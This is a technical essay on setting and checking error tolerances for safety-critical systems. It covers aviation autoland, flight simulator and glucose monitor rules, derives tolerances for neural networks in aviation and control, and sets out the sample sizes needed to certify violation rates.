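An automatic landing system controls the aircraft until its wheels are on the runway. For touchdown, EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) sets fixed limits on the runway and on the aircraft. The accompanying guidance gives acceptable probabilities of exceeding each limit.

| Event | Probability when all conditions vary as expected | Probability with one condition at its worst |
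|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 metres past the runway threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown more than 823 metres past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | not applicable |
| Touchdown more than 914 metres past the threshold | not applicable | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load on the structure above its limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

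These probabilities are per landing, whereas aviation safety objectives are usually per flight hour. The specification sets the distances but requires only that exceeding them be "improbable". EASA may accept other probabilities if a particular aircraft's characteristics justify them. The specification is from Issue 2 (May 2022), which is still the edition in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022).

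EASA does not explain each number, but most follow from the runway's lighting and dimensions. The 823-metre limit is where the touchdown-zone lights end. The 21-metre limit is based on a runway 45 metres wide and leaves 1.5 metres between the outer wheels and the edge. A manufacturer can apply for a different limit if the aircraft will use only wider runways, or runways with shoulders that can bear its weight. The limits along the runway are one-sided tolerances, one for landing short and another for landing long.

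The table has two columns of probabilities because a probability taken over all landings, like an average, can hide a high risk in rare conditions. Suppose that strong crosswinds occur on 1 per cent of landings and that the system lands too far from the centreline on one in 20,000 of those, and never otherwise. The probability over all landings is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below 10⁻⁶, but in strong crosswinds it is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher. For the right-hand column, which is meant to catch such cases, the manufacturer sets one condition, such as the aircraft's weight or centre of gravity, to its most adverse value and lets the others vary normally. For wind, EASA adjusts the acceptable probability according to how often that wind occurs.

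The guidance treats individual airports similarly. The left-hand probabilities cover every runway the aircraft might use. The manufacturer may use the right-hand values for one particular runway whose slope, altitude and radio guidance are already known. EASA thus tolerates a risk on a single difficult runway ten times as high as the average over all runways.

Flight tests alone cannot confirm probabilities this small. Manufacturers typically make about 100 test landings, and 100 successful landings are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 100. EASA therefore asks for an analysis, such as a simulation, that varies the aircraft's configuration, its weight, the wind and the guidance signals. Manufacturers use the test landings to check that the simulation is realistic. The claim of one in a million depends on how well the simulation reproduces rare conditions.

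Elsewhere in the same rules, EASA uses averages but adds a margin for the spread. To calculate the required landing distance, the manufacturer takes the average touchdown point and adds three standard deviations. If touchdown points follow a Gaussian distribution, about one landing in 740 touches down beyond that point. The manufacturer then multiplies the result by 1.15. The rules also limit the spread for automatic speed control, where two standard deviations of the airspeed must be within 5 knots of the programmed speed.

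### Flight simulators

A training simulator contains a mathematical model of an aircraft, so its qualification tests resemble the evaluation of a regression model. An operator repeats a manoeuvre from a real flight test in the simulator and plots both recordings over time. The *14CFR60 Searchable Version*, an undated copy of the US rules from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), specifies how far apart the curves may be.

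In a normal take-off, the simulator must match the aircraft to within 3 knots of airspeed, 1.5 degrees of pitch, 1.5 degrees of angle of attack and 6 metres of height. The comparison runs from brake release until the aircraft is at least 61 metres above the ground. If an engine fails during take-off, the simulator must also match roll and sideslip to within 2 degrees and heading to within 3 degrees. In an emergency descent, it must match airspeed to within 5 knots.

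Many entries give both an absolute and a relative tolerance, and the operator may use the less restrictive one. For the rate of climb, these are 100 feet per minute and 5 per cent, so the absolute tolerance is wider below 2,000 feet per minute and the relative tolerance is wider above that. Where the table gives only a percentage, the FAA generally applies it to the largest value that the quantity reaches in normal operation, which makes the tolerance constant.

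The FAA says it has tolerances because mathematical models and the data used to check them "are often inexact", so the limits partly allow for errors in the reference data. According to a copy of the rules on the website CustomsMobile, the permitted difference is generally 40 per cent of the usual one when the reference comes from a manufacturer's simulation instead of a flight, because the two results being compared then come from the same underlying model and should agree more closely. A 3-knot tolerance, for example, becomes 1.2 knots. The operator may exceed this reduced tolerance if there is an adequate explanation.

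The simulator rules set no violation rate. A test fails when its results "clearly fall outside" the tolerance, and the guidance calls for good engineering judgement. If the simulator's curve cannot match the reference flight's throughout a manoeuvre, the operator must justify the difference by comparing other related quantities. This flexibility is practical for a training device checked against a few noisy reference flights, but two inspectors could reach different conclusions about the same brief deviation.

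The FAA also forbids operators from programming a simulator so that its model is correct only at the test points. Machine-learning developers face the same problem when they tune a model to do well on one test set.

Tests of cockpit sound in flight simulators include a limit on mean absolute error. The operator compares loudness in 26 frequency bands. When the simulator first qualifies, each band should be within 5 decibels of the aircraft recording. Some bands may differ by more, but no more than two in a row, and no band may differ by more than 7 decibels. At later checks, the difference from the first evaluation must not exceed 5 decibels in three consecutive bands, and the average absolute difference must not exceed 2 decibels.

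CustomsMobile's copy includes a worked example for a related frequency test, in which the average difference is 1.1 decibels and the largest is 3. But taken literally, the criteria for later checks would also accept a simulator with one band wrong by 26 decibels and the other 25 exactly right, because the average difference would be 1 decibel and no three consecutive bands would be outside the limit. The 7-decibel maximum would rule this out, but it applies only to the first evaluation.

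### Continuous glucose monitors

A continuous glucose monitor uses a sensor to estimate a person's blood glucose concentration. Some monitors send their readings to a system that doses insulin automatically. If a reading is too high, the system may give insulin to somebody whose glucose is already low. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets accuracy requirements for monitors intended to work with such systems. FDA first applied this classification in 2018, to the Dexcom G6.

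The manufacturer must run a clinical study comparing sensor readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The requirements for adults depend on the sensor reading, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

| Sensor reading | Narrow limit | Share required within it | Wide limit | Share required within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | ±15 mg/dL | more than 85% | ±40 mg/dL | more than 98% |
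| 70 to 180 | ±15% | more than 70% | ±40% | more than 99% |
| Above 180 | ±15% | more than 80% | ±40% | more than 99% |

The percentages are relative to the laboratory value. More than 87 per cent of readings over the whole range must also be within 20 per cent of that value.

The bands prevent good performance at common glucose levels from compensating for poor performance at rare ones. Suppose that 4 per cent of readings are below 70 and half of these miss the narrow limit. That adds only 2 percentage points to the overall violation rate, but the monitor fails because only 50 per cent of its low readings are accurate enough. Because the bands are based on the sensor reading, a dosing system can also determine which band applies without the laboratory value, which it never receives.

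The narrow limit is a fixed amount for readings below 70 mg/dL and a percentage of the true value from 70 up, so the permitted error jumps at that point. For a true value of 70, it is 15 mg/dL if the sensor shows 69 and 10.5 mg/dL if it shows 71. Although the limit is tighter just above 70, the share of readings that must meet it falls from 85 to 70 per cent. FDA links the requirements as a whole to the risk of wrong treatment but does not explain the individual numbers.

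#### Confidence bounds and forbidden errors

For every share in the table, the manufacturer has to show that a lower confidence bound exceeds the requirement. The share observed in a study is not enough, because it may be higher than the monitor's true share by chance. A one-sided 95 per cent lower bound allows for this, and is above the true share in at most 5 per cent of studies.

For 200 readings below 70 mg/dL, about 179 (89.5 per cent) would have to be within 15 mg/dL. For 2,000 readings, about 1,727 (86.4 per cent) would be enough. A manufacturer that runs a larger study can therefore pass with a result closer to 85 per cent. Both figures assume that the readings are independent. Readings from the same person tend to have similar errors, so a real study needs more readings for the same confidence.

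The wide limits require a fairly large study even for an excellent monitor. If no reading in a band is wrong by more than 40 per cent, the manufacturer still needs 299 independent readings before the lower bound exceeds 99 per cent.

No sensor reading in the study may be below 70 mg/dL when the laboratory value is above 180, or above 180 when the laboratory value is below 70, because either error would suggest the opposite of the right treatment. At most 1 per cent of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in the other direction.

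FDA also requires evidence that accuracy stays consistent for as long as a person wears the sensor. For children, the manufacturer must show similar accuracy or justify why separate data are unnecessary. The label must describe accuracy in five ranges of glucose, with separate data for each place on the body where people may wear the sensor.

#### Mean absolute relative difference

Manufacturers and researchers often summarise a monitor's accuracy in a single number, the mean absolute relative difference (MARD). For sensor readings ŷᵢ and laboratory values yᵢ,

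MARD = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / yᵢ.

MARD is the MAE of the relative errors and hides violations in the same way. A monitor that is wrong by 10 per cent on every reading has a MARD of 10 per cent. One that is wrong by 5 per cent on 96 per cent of readings and shows double the true value on the rest has a MARD of 8.8 per cent. The second monitor has the lower MARD, but too many of its errors exceed 40 per cent for it to meet FDA's criteria. It would sometimes show a dangerously low value of 60 as a normal 120. The first monitor meets all the limits on individual readings.

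MARD also depends on who took part in the study. A monitor that is always wrong by 10 mg/dL has a relative error of 5 per cent at a glucose level of 200 mg/dL and nearly 17 per cent at 60. Its MARD is 7.5 per cent in a study with half the measurements at 100 and half at 200, but 10.4 per cent in a study with a quarter at 60, half at 100 and a quarter at 200.

Mean absolute relative differences (MARDs) from different studies are hard to compare unless the participants had similar glucose levels. FDA's accuracy criteria do not include a maximum MARD.

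### How the designs differ

| Rule | What the limit depends on | Permitted violations | Restriction on larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter test | altitude | none at the test points | the limit itself |
| Altitude reports in operation | nothing | 5% | none |
| RNP | type of route or approach | 5% of flight time | alert tied to twice the distance |
| Automatic landing | direction of the error | 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁵ with one condition at its worst | none |
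| Simulator take-off | quantity and manoeuvre | no stated rate | engineering judgement |
| Simulator sound, first evaluation | nothing | some bands, at most two in a row | 7 decibels |
| Glucose monitor | sensor reading | less than 15, 30 or 20%, by band | ±40 limits and forbidden errors |

The designs would give different results for the two distance-estimating models from the discussion of MAE. Model A is always wrong by 1.9 metres, and model B is wrong by 10 metres on 2 per cent of inputs. A hard limit of 2 metres, as in the altimeter test, rejects model B as soon as a test includes one of those inputs. A rule that allows 5 per cent of errors to exceed 2 metres accepts both models, but it rejects model B if it also requires 99 per cent of errors to be below 4 metres.

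A wider limit matters most when the narrow one allows frequent violations. RNP allows them for 5 per cent of the time and the glucose rule for up to 30 per cent of readings in one band, so both also restrict larger errors. A wider limit is less necessary for automatic landing, where the rule allows violations only about once in a million landings. However, no manufacturer can measure so low a probability directly. The glucose limits are easy to check in a clinical study, but they do not rule out every error above 40 per cent. A monitor may occasionally read 120 when the true value is 60 and still comply.

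## How experts derive a tolerance where no rule gives one

No rule limits the error of a network that predicts where a helicopter will be in ten seconds, so its developers have to work out a tolerance themselves. Dalla Corte proposes a procedure for doing so.

### An order of precedence

Dalla Corte calls the largest error that the application can accept the operational tolerance, L. The tolerance τ that developers use to count violations must not be larger than L. They look for L in three places, in this order:

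1. an applicable rule, such as the manual on performance-based navigation or a minimum performance standard for the equipment;
2. the tolerance of an equivalent conventional system;
3. engineering judgement, agreed with the aviation authority.

At the second step, a network that replaced the calculation inside an altimeter could use the altimeter's existing tolerance, which is 80 feet at an altitude of 10,000 feet. This assumes that the rest of the aircraft can already handle errors of that size, which is reasonable only if the network's errors last about as long as the original calculation's and are as likely to go in either direction.

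For the third step, Dalla Corte suggests two formulas, one based on what the system can withstand and the other on the noise in the data.

### Dividing the margin by the sensitivity

The first formula is

L ≤ Δmax / k.

Δmax is the largest deviation the system permits in the quantity that matters for safety. The sensitivity k is the largest factor by which the system amplifies an error in the model's output. If software converts the output into another quantity, k is the slope of that conversion. With several outputs, k comes from the Jacobian, the table of all the slopes.

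Suppose a model estimates the distance to the runway, and software multiplies it by 0.052 to find the correct height on a 3-degree approach. A distance error of 100 metres then changes the height by 5.2 metres, so k is 0.052. If the aircraft may be at most 10 metres from the correct height, the tolerance L on the distance error is 10/0.052, or about 190 metres.

This calculation allots the whole margin to the model's error. But the altimeter can also be off by up to 20 feet (6.1 metres) at an altitude of 1,000 feet. Subtracting that leaves 3.9 metres for the model's error and reduces L to about 75 metres.

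The sensitivity often varies with the input. Suppose another model estimates the speed v of a taxiing aircraft, and software calculates the stopping distance as v²/(2a), where the deceleration a is 6 metres per second squared. The slope of this function is v/a, so if the stopping distance may be wrong by up to 2 metres, the speed may be wrong by up to 0.78 metres per second at 30 knots but only 0.39 at 60 knots. A constant tolerance has to use the stricter value at both speeds, whereas a tolerance that varies with the input can be looser at the lower speed.

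The slope gives the effect of an error accurately only when the error is very small. At 30 knots, overestimating the speed by the full 0.78 metres per second changes the stopping distance by 2.05 metres, slightly more than permitted. Engineers can avoid this by using the steepest slope within the range of possible errors, or by calculating the effect of the error directly.

Somebody still has to use judgement to choose Δmax in the formula. But pilots and engineers can judge how far an aircraft may be from the correct height more easily than they can judge the acceptable error of a neural network.

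### Using the noise in the data

The second formula is

σ ≤ L ≤ kσ,

where σ measures the random noise in the data, which even the best possible model cannot predict. Dalla Corte calls σ a variance, but a variance has squared units, so the formula makes sense only if σ is a standard deviation. Here k is a multiple that the engineers choose. It has nothing to do with the sensitivity in the first formula, and the thesis suggests no value for it.

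The lower limit helps check whether a tolerance is achievable, but σ, the standard deviation of the noise, is too low a limit. If the noise is Gaussian, even a perfect model is wrong by more than σ on 32 per cent of inputs and by more than 2σ on 4.6 per cent. Where a failure would be Major, Dalla Corte allows errors to exceed the tolerance on at most 5 per cent of inputs, so a perfect model would need a tolerance of about 2σ to pass.

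The upper limit depends on how accurate predictions can be given the noise, not on how large an error is safe. Suppose noise scatters the helicopter's position ten seconds ahead with a standard deviation σ of 40 metres, and the engineers choose k = 3. The tolerance may be as large as 120 metres. If they fit a noisier sensor and σ rises to 60 metres, the permitted tolerance rises to 180 metres, although the runway is no wider.

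A sounder approach is to derive the tolerance from the system's margin and then compare it with the noise. If the tolerance is well below 2σ, even a perfect model will often violate it. The engineers then need better data, a shorter prediction horizon or a system with a larger margin, because widening the tolerance would only hide the problem.

### The runway tolerance

For the runway network, Dalla Corte finds a tolerance at the first step and needs neither formula. He starts from RNP 0.3, the navigation requirement for the approach, which is 0.3 nautical miles (NM). The calculation has three parts:

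- The network has two outputs, and in the worst case both are wrong at once. The total error is then the diagonal of a square, so he divides 0.3 NM by √2, which gives 0.21 NM, and rounds down to 0.2 NM.
- A degree of latitude is about 60 NM, so 0.2 NM corresponds to 0.0033 degrees of latitude.
- At 45 degrees north, a degree of longitude is only about 42 NM, so 0.2 NM corresponds to 0.0047 degrees of longitude. He applies the stricter value, 0.0033 degrees, to both outputs.

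The rounding and the choice of the stricter value are both conservative. At 45 degrees north, the east–west limit is only 0.14 NM, or about 260 metres.

Even so, the tolerance is very wide for a ten-second prediction. The north–south tolerance is 0.2 NM, or about 370 metres. At 120 to 160 knots, the helicopter covers 0.33 to 0.44 NM in ten seconds, so the permitted error is 45 to 60 per cent of the distance flown.

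A network that meets this tolerance may predict no better than software that assumes the helicopter will keep its present speed and direction. Suppose the helicopter instead turns at 3 degrees per second while flying at 140 knots. In ten seconds it turns through 30 degrees, the entire range of tracks that the network's operational design domain (ODD) permits, but the straight-line prediction is still only about 190 metres off, well within the tolerance.

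The tolerance is also wide compared with the runway. A sideways error of 370 metres is about eight times the width of a 45-metre runway. One kilometre from the threshold, it changes the apparent direction to the runway by 20 degrees. An error this large could badly mislead a pilot without violating the tolerance.

One reason is that the calculation gives a single component the whole navigation allowance. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in the estimated position and in how the pilot follows the path take up 0.1 and 0.15 NM of the 0.3 NM allowance. If the errors can all add up in the same direction, 0.05 NM remains for the network, or about 65 metres for each output after dividing by √2. If they are independent and engineers combine them by adding their squares, √(0.3² − 0.1² − 0.15²) = 0.24 NM remains, or about 310 metres for each output, nearly five times as much.

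RNP also limits the aircraft's actual position, whereas the network's error affects only the predicted position on the display. Connecting the two requires the sensitivity k, because a wrong prediction moves the aircraft only to the extent that the pilot acts on it. The order of precedence skips this calculation whenever a rule seems to apply, so a loosely related rule can replace a better method. Developers could avoid this by working through every step they can and using the strictest result.

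### Why control theory needs a limit on every input

Control engineers have methods for designing systems that withstand any disturbance up to a given size. These methods define the margin and the sensitivity precisely, but they need a limit on each individual error. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) studies controllers that rely on a map learned from noisy measurements. It shows that guaranteeing robustness requires quantifying the map's uncertainty at each input, so an average over a test set is not enough.

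Engineers can also set the tolerance first and then find where the model meets it. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) estimates the region around the training data in which the error of a learned perception map stays below a chosen bound γ. The region depends on how quickly the error can grow with distance from the training data. The controller then relies on the bound inside that region, which amounts to shrinking the operational design domain (ODD) to fit the tolerance.

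*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) derives a limit of this kind for a simple model that averages the recorded values of nearby training inputs. The limit holds with a chosen probability for any one fixed input, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit that holds for all inputs at once.

### The error that a model-predictive controller can absorb

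A model-predictive controller solves an optimisation problem at every time step. It computes the next N control inputs, such as thrust settings, to move the system towards its target while minimising an objective function and staying within the system's constraints. It applies the first control input and then repeats the calculation. This takes a lot of computation, so engineers sometimes train a neural network to imitate the controller. The network is a regression model, and the true value for each prediction is the control input that the original controller would have computed.

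Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, treat the network's error as a disturbance that the controller must withstand. They require the error to be at most ε in every permitted state, so ε is a constant per-input tolerance.

Their derivation follows the error through the system. Let s_u be the largest change in the next state for each unit of change in the control input. An error of ε then moves the next state by at most s_u·ε. Let s_x be the largest factor by which a gap between two states can grow in one step. If the network makes an error at every step, the gap between the planned and the actual state after n steps is at most

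rₙ = s_u·ε·(1 + s_x + s_x² + … + s_xⁿ⁻¹).

The controller allows for this gap by planning within tighter constraints. It keeps the planned state n steps ahead at least rₙ inside the real limits, and the control input at least ε inside its own. The actual system then stays within the real limits even if every error is as large as permitted.

The plan must also end near the target, in a region where a simpler backup controller can take over. Let V be a measure of the distance from the target. The plan has to end where V is at most α_v, while the backup controller works wherever V is at most α. An error at the first step can grow by a factor of s_x at each of the remaining N − 1 steps. If s_V is the steepest slope of V, the error must satisfy

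ε ≤ (α − α_v) / (s_u·s_V·s_xᴺ⁻¹).

This has the same form as Dalla Corte's first formula. The gap between the two regions is the margin, and the product in the denominator is the sensitivity. When the condition holds, the controller can always find another valid plan, and the system stays close to its target.

The same margin must also cover other disturbances. If outside influences can move the state by up to ε_ν at each step, Alsmeier and colleagues replace s_u·ε with s_u·ε + ε_ν when calculating the gap. The runway example does not divide its margin between model error and other disturbances in this way.

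#### What a wide tolerance costs

One example is a simulated drone that moves vertically. Its altitude may range over 60 metres and its velocity over 50 metres per second, and its thrust may vary between −30 and 30 newtons. The tolerance on the thrust is 3 newtons, s_u is 0.05, s_x is 1.05 and the plan covers 30 steps. By the last planned step, the gap has grown to about 9.4. Removing that much from both ends of each range shrinks the planner's altitude range by about 31 per cent and its velocity range by about 37 per cent.

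By the same formula, a tolerance of 1 newton would take up only 11 and 13 per cent of the two ranges. At 8 newtons, almost no permitted velocity would remain at the end of the plan. A longer plan would take up more of the ranges, because the gap has more time to grow. The calculation combines metres and metres per second in a single distance, so a change of units would alter these percentages.

Alsmeier and colleagues choose the tolerance before they design the controller. They start from the error they expect at the training points, which they may estimate from experience, "an engineering guess" or a trial network. For the drone, a trial network had errors of up to about 2 newtons, so they chose 3. Like Dalla Corte's second formula, this method starts from what is achievable, but the controller must then withstand the chosen error. If that error is too large, the design fails before anyone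 uses the controller.

In their other example, a chemical reactor, the tolerance is 0.05 moles per litre, or 10 per cent of the range of the control input. By the same formula, this tolerance takes up about a quarter of the permitted range of each concentration. In 16,000 simulated control steps, the network violated no constraint, and its largest error was 0.00086, nearly 60 times smaller than the tolerance.

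A smaller tolerance would have given the planner more margin but made the network harder to certify. The reactor's sensitivities are numerical estimates, and if the true values are higher, the controller can absorb less error than calculated.

### An error budget for a control barrier function

A control barrier function describes safety with a single number, h. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, so for a mobile robot it could be the distance to an obstacle minus the required clearance. The controller must satisfy a condition that limits how quickly h may approach zero. Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, use the condition

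ψ = ḧ + (γ₀ + γ₁)·ḣ + γ₀γ₁·h ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and ḧ is the rate at which ḣ changes. As long as ψ stays at or above zero, a robot that starts in a safe state remains in one. The settings γ₀ and γ₁ determine how cautious it is.

A neural network helps choose these settings by predicting a danger score for each candidate pair. Software then averages the candidates, giving less weight to those with higher scores. An error in the scores can therefore make the robot's behavior too risky.

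Li and colleagues follow this error through two steps. If every score is wrong by at most ε, the chosen settings change by at most s_γ·ε. The value of ψ then changes by at most s_ψ·s_γ·ε, where s_γ and s_ψ are again the largest slopes. If ψ would be at least δ with perfect scores, the robot stays safe as long as the error is no larger than

ε* = δ / (s_ψ·s_γ).

Their values are about 3.8 for s_ψ and 1.41 for s_γ. With a margin of δ = 10, which they use in one calculation, the budget is about 1.9. But the network's root mean squared error (RMSE) on the test data was 2.83, even after they removed harmful training examples. If every error were within a constant tolerance, the RMSE would be too, so an RMSE above that tolerance proves that the model violates it.

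For the same margin, Li and colleagues calculate that the robot has at least a 93 per cent probability of staying safe. That probability is hard to reconcile with the test error, unless the RMSE is on a different scale from the danger score. They also calculate that certifying the robot would require a margin of at least 47.7, which corresponds to an error of about 8.9.

Part of the margin must also cover any fall in ψ between updates from the robot's control computer. If ψ can fall by up to 20 per second and the computer updates the controls ten times a second, ψ can fall by up to 2 between updates. A margin of 10 then leaves 8 for prediction errors, which reduces the error budget from 1.9 to 1.5. If the network's errors reached 1.9, they would use up the whole margin, and the computer would have to update the controls continuously.

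The budget assumes the worst case at every step, so exceeding it does not necessarily cause an accident. In a simulation with 16 obstacles, the robot with the original network had three collisions, and the one with the improved network had none. A tolerance derived this way is often stricter than necessary, whereas the runway tolerance is too loose to rule out dangerous guidance.

### Several outputs and limits on the response

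A model with several outputs usually needs a separate tolerance for each. In *Adapting neural operators for mechanics decisions under changing operating conditions*, Jha, Enakoutsa and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how a small platform moves in a magnetic field. They allow errors of up to 0.05 millimetres in the horizontal and vertical movement, 0.2887 degrees in the rotation and 0.01 in the strain, which measures how much the material deforms. To combine the errors, they divide each one by its tolerance, which removes the units, and take the largest ratio.

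Jha and colleagues also distinguish prediction error from the platform's movement, which has its own limits. The strain must not exceed 0.10, and the permitted error is a tenth of that limit. But for vertical drift, the limit and the permitted error are both 0.05 millimetres. If the network predicts a drift of 0.04 millimetres and is wrong by 0.05, the real drift could be 0.09 millimetres, nearly twice the limit, even though the prediction is within the error tolerance.

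Engineers can prevent this by subtracting the error tolerance from the limit, as the model-predictive controller does when it tightens its constraints. With a limit of 0.05 millimetres and an error tolerance of 0.01, the software would accept predicted drifts of up to 0.04 millimetres, but with the present tolerance of 0.05 it could accept only a prediction of zero.

### Tolerances near zero

When the true value is near zero, a relative tolerance can be smaller than the measurement noise. *Intervention anchors and scientific verification in synthetic vascular predictive representations* (You, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined this with simulated measurements. The true signal ranged from 0.000001 to 1, and the noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 0.0001. Half the measurements came from a working system and half from a faulty one that reversed the signal's sign.

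They compared three tolerances on the same measurements: an absolute tolerance of 5σ, a relative tolerance of 5 per cent of the signal, and a hybrid equal to the larger of the two. The results below are for a signal of 0.0001, the same size as the noise.

| Tolerance | Permitted error | Working system rejected | Faulty system detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.0005 | 0.00% | 0.15% |
| Relative | 0.000005 | 95.90% | 99.41% |
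| Hybrid | 0.0005 | 0.00% | 0.15% |

The relative tolerance detected almost every fault, but only because it rejected almost everything. The other two tolerances accepted the working system but missed nearly all the faults. Reversing the sign of a signal of 0.0001 creates an error of 0.0002, well below the permitted 0.0005. The absolute tolerance detects half of the faults at a signal of 0.00025 and about 99.9 per cent at 0.0004, according to the formula that You and colleagues give.

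The hybrid tolerance becomes relative for signals above 0.01, where 5 per cent of the signal exceeds 5σ. It avoids pointless rejections near zero, but no tolerance can recover a signal lost in the noise. You et al. tested only one kind of fault with a known noise level, and do not claim that their tolerances suit other applications.

Their fixed minimum comes from the noise, which is reasonable for checking whether a measurement agrees with a known value. In a safety-critical system, the minimum should come from the system's margin instead. The noise then determines whether a test can show if the model meets it.

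### Reference values that are themselves noisy

Developers can subtract the maximum error of the recorded values from the tolerance only if they know that maximum. Satellite positions usually have no firm maximum error, so developers have to decide how many standard deviations of the error to subtract.

Suppose each position fix has a standard deviation of 3 metres in a given direction. A displacement calculated from two independent fixes then has a standard deviation of 4.2 metres, and subtracting twice that amount takes 8.5 metres off the tolerance. This is about 2 per cent of a 370-metre tolerance but 28 per cent of a 30-metre one. A stricter tolerance may therefore require better reference data as well as a better model.

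Noise can also make a good model look worse than it is. If a network's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 metres, 0.27 per cent of them exceed 30 metres. Noise in the displacement raises the standard deviation of the measured errors to 10.9 metres and roughly doubles the apparent violation rate, to 0.57 per cent. The real effect may be smaller, because two fixes taken ten seconds apart often share part of their error, and the shared part cancels out in the displacement.

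Dalla Corte suggests having a group of experts label the data to reduce noise in the reference values. That can help when people mark runways in photographs, but the runway network learns from recorded positions, so a more accurate position sensor on the test flights would help it more.

### When experts disagree

At the third step, Dalla Corte requires the developer and the aviation authority to agree on the tolerance, but he gives no method for resolving a disagreement. He warns that expert judgement can introduce bias when engineers define the ODD, because they may overlook conditions that affect the network. Expert judgement can also introduce bias when they set a tolerance.

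Experts can use the first formula to find out where they disagree. Suppose one engineer proposes a tolerance of 60 metres for sideways errors one kilometre from the runway, and another proposes 180 metres. Both accept that the helicopter may be at most 90 metres from the centreline at that point. The first engineer assumes pilots follow the guidance completely, so k is 1, and reserves 30 metres for errors in the estimated position. The second reserves nothing and assumes pilots cross-check the guidance and correct only half as much as it suggests, so k is 0.5.

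Averaging the two proposals would give 120 metres, which neither engineer's reasoning supports. Instead, they can find k by giving pilots in a simulator guidance with known errors and measuring how far the pilots drift from the centreline. They can calculate the error in the estimated position from the sensor's specifications. If they had disagreed about the 90 metres, the authority would have had to decide, because that figure also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which an experiment can't determine.

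The engineers do not always need to agree on a tolerance. If the network's violation rate is acceptable with a tolerance of 60 metres, it is also acceptable with one of 180 metres, because every error within 60 metres is also within 180.

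## Measuring and reporting violation rates

Once engineers have a tolerance, they can run the model on a test set and measure its violation rate, or exceedance rate in Dalla Corte's terms:

ExR(τ) = (number of test inputs with |e| > τ) / (number of test inputs).

If 36 of 2,000 test inputs have errors above the tolerance, the exceedance rate is 1.8 per cent. The idea comes from aircraft monitoring, where software flags recorded values that cross preset limits. The rate can be calculated without knowing how the developer trained the model. An aircraft manufacturer can therefore write a maximum rate into a contract, and the supplier can check that the model meets it before installation.

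Dalla Corte treats the exceedance rate as an estimate of the probability that the model fails on an input. He makes four assumptions:

- the test data are complete and representative of real operation;
- the recorded reference values are accurate;
- the relationship between inputs and true values stays the same over time;
- the tolerance is well calibrated.

The third assumption is easy to overlook. If a new approach procedure makes pilots turn later, the same twelve seconds of flight data are followed by a different position ten seconds later. The violation rate measured on old recordings is then no longer correct, even though the network has not changed.

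### The proposed limits

Dalla Corte proposes one limit for the whole test set and a looser one for critical operating regions, where the model performs worst or has the least data. Both limits depend on how severe the worst misleading output would be.

| Failure severity | Whole test set | Each critical region |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% − ε | 15% |
| Major | 5% − ε | 7.5% |
| Hazardous | 3% − ε | 4.5% |
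| Catastrophic | 1% − ε | 1.5% |

The generalisation margin ε allows for the chance that the model did better on the test set than it will in service. The last two rows are provisional because EASA, in its concept paper, does not yet accept learned components whose failure would be Hazardous or Catastrophic.

The limits are loose for a safety-critical system. If the runway network made five predictions a second, a 5 per cent rate would mean one violation every four seconds on average. Dalla Corte calls the values ambitious for current technology but achievable, so he based them partly on what developers can demonstrate. He expects designers to add monitors, fallback functions and human oversight rather than rely on the limits alone to ensure safety. The limits also apply per input, so engineers cannot compare them directly with aviation's objectives, which are set per flight hour.

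The thesis applies the Major row to its hypothetical runway network but reports no measured exceedance rate, so it provides no evidence that a real network would meet the 5 per cent limit.

### How many samples the margin needs

Dalla Corte requires the true failure probability p to be within ε of the measured rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is 0.0001. In other words, at most one test set in 10,000 may be misleading by more than ε. He lets developers choose how to calculate ε and suggests Hoeffding's inequality, which for n independent observations is

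P(|p − ExR| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

With δ = 0.0001, a margin ε of 1 percentage point requires about 49,500 independent samples. With fewer than about 2,000 samples, ε exceeds 5 percentage points, so the limit "5% − ε" is negative and even a model with no violations fails.

An exact binomial test needs far fewer samples. If the network's true violation rate were 5 per cent, the probability of finding no violations in 180 independent samples would be 0.95¹⁸⁰, or just under 0.0001. A developer who finds none in 180 samples can therefore exclude a rate of 5 per cent or more at the same δ.

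The two sample sizes differ mainly because 180 samples are enough only if none is a violation, while 49,500 give a margin of 1 percentage point at any measured rate. If the measured rate is 4 per cent, the exact test needs roughly 6,300 samples to exclude a true rate of 5 per cent, which is still about an eighth of Hoeffding's figure.

Most of the remaining difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any true rate, including 50 per cent, where the variance of a single observation is largest, at 0.25. At a rate of 5 per cent, the variance is only 0.0475. The inequality also covers overestimates of the failure probability, although only underestimates are dangerous. This adds less than a tenth to the sample size.

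| Independent samples | Hoeffding margin ε | Highest rate that passes with Hoeffding | Highest rate that passes the exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 16.6 points | none | 0% |
| 500 | 10.0 points | none | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 4.98 points | 0% | 3.25% |
| 10,000 | 2.2 points | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 49,500 | 1.0 point | 4.0% | 4.6% |

A developer should plan to test more than the minimum of 180 samples. A network with a true violation rate of 1 per cent, well within the limit, has only a 16 per cent chance of getting through 180 samples without a violation. With 500 samples, the exact test allows eight violations, and the same network passes about 93 per cent of the time. The developer has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding samples until the result is good enough makes a network over the limit more likely to pass.

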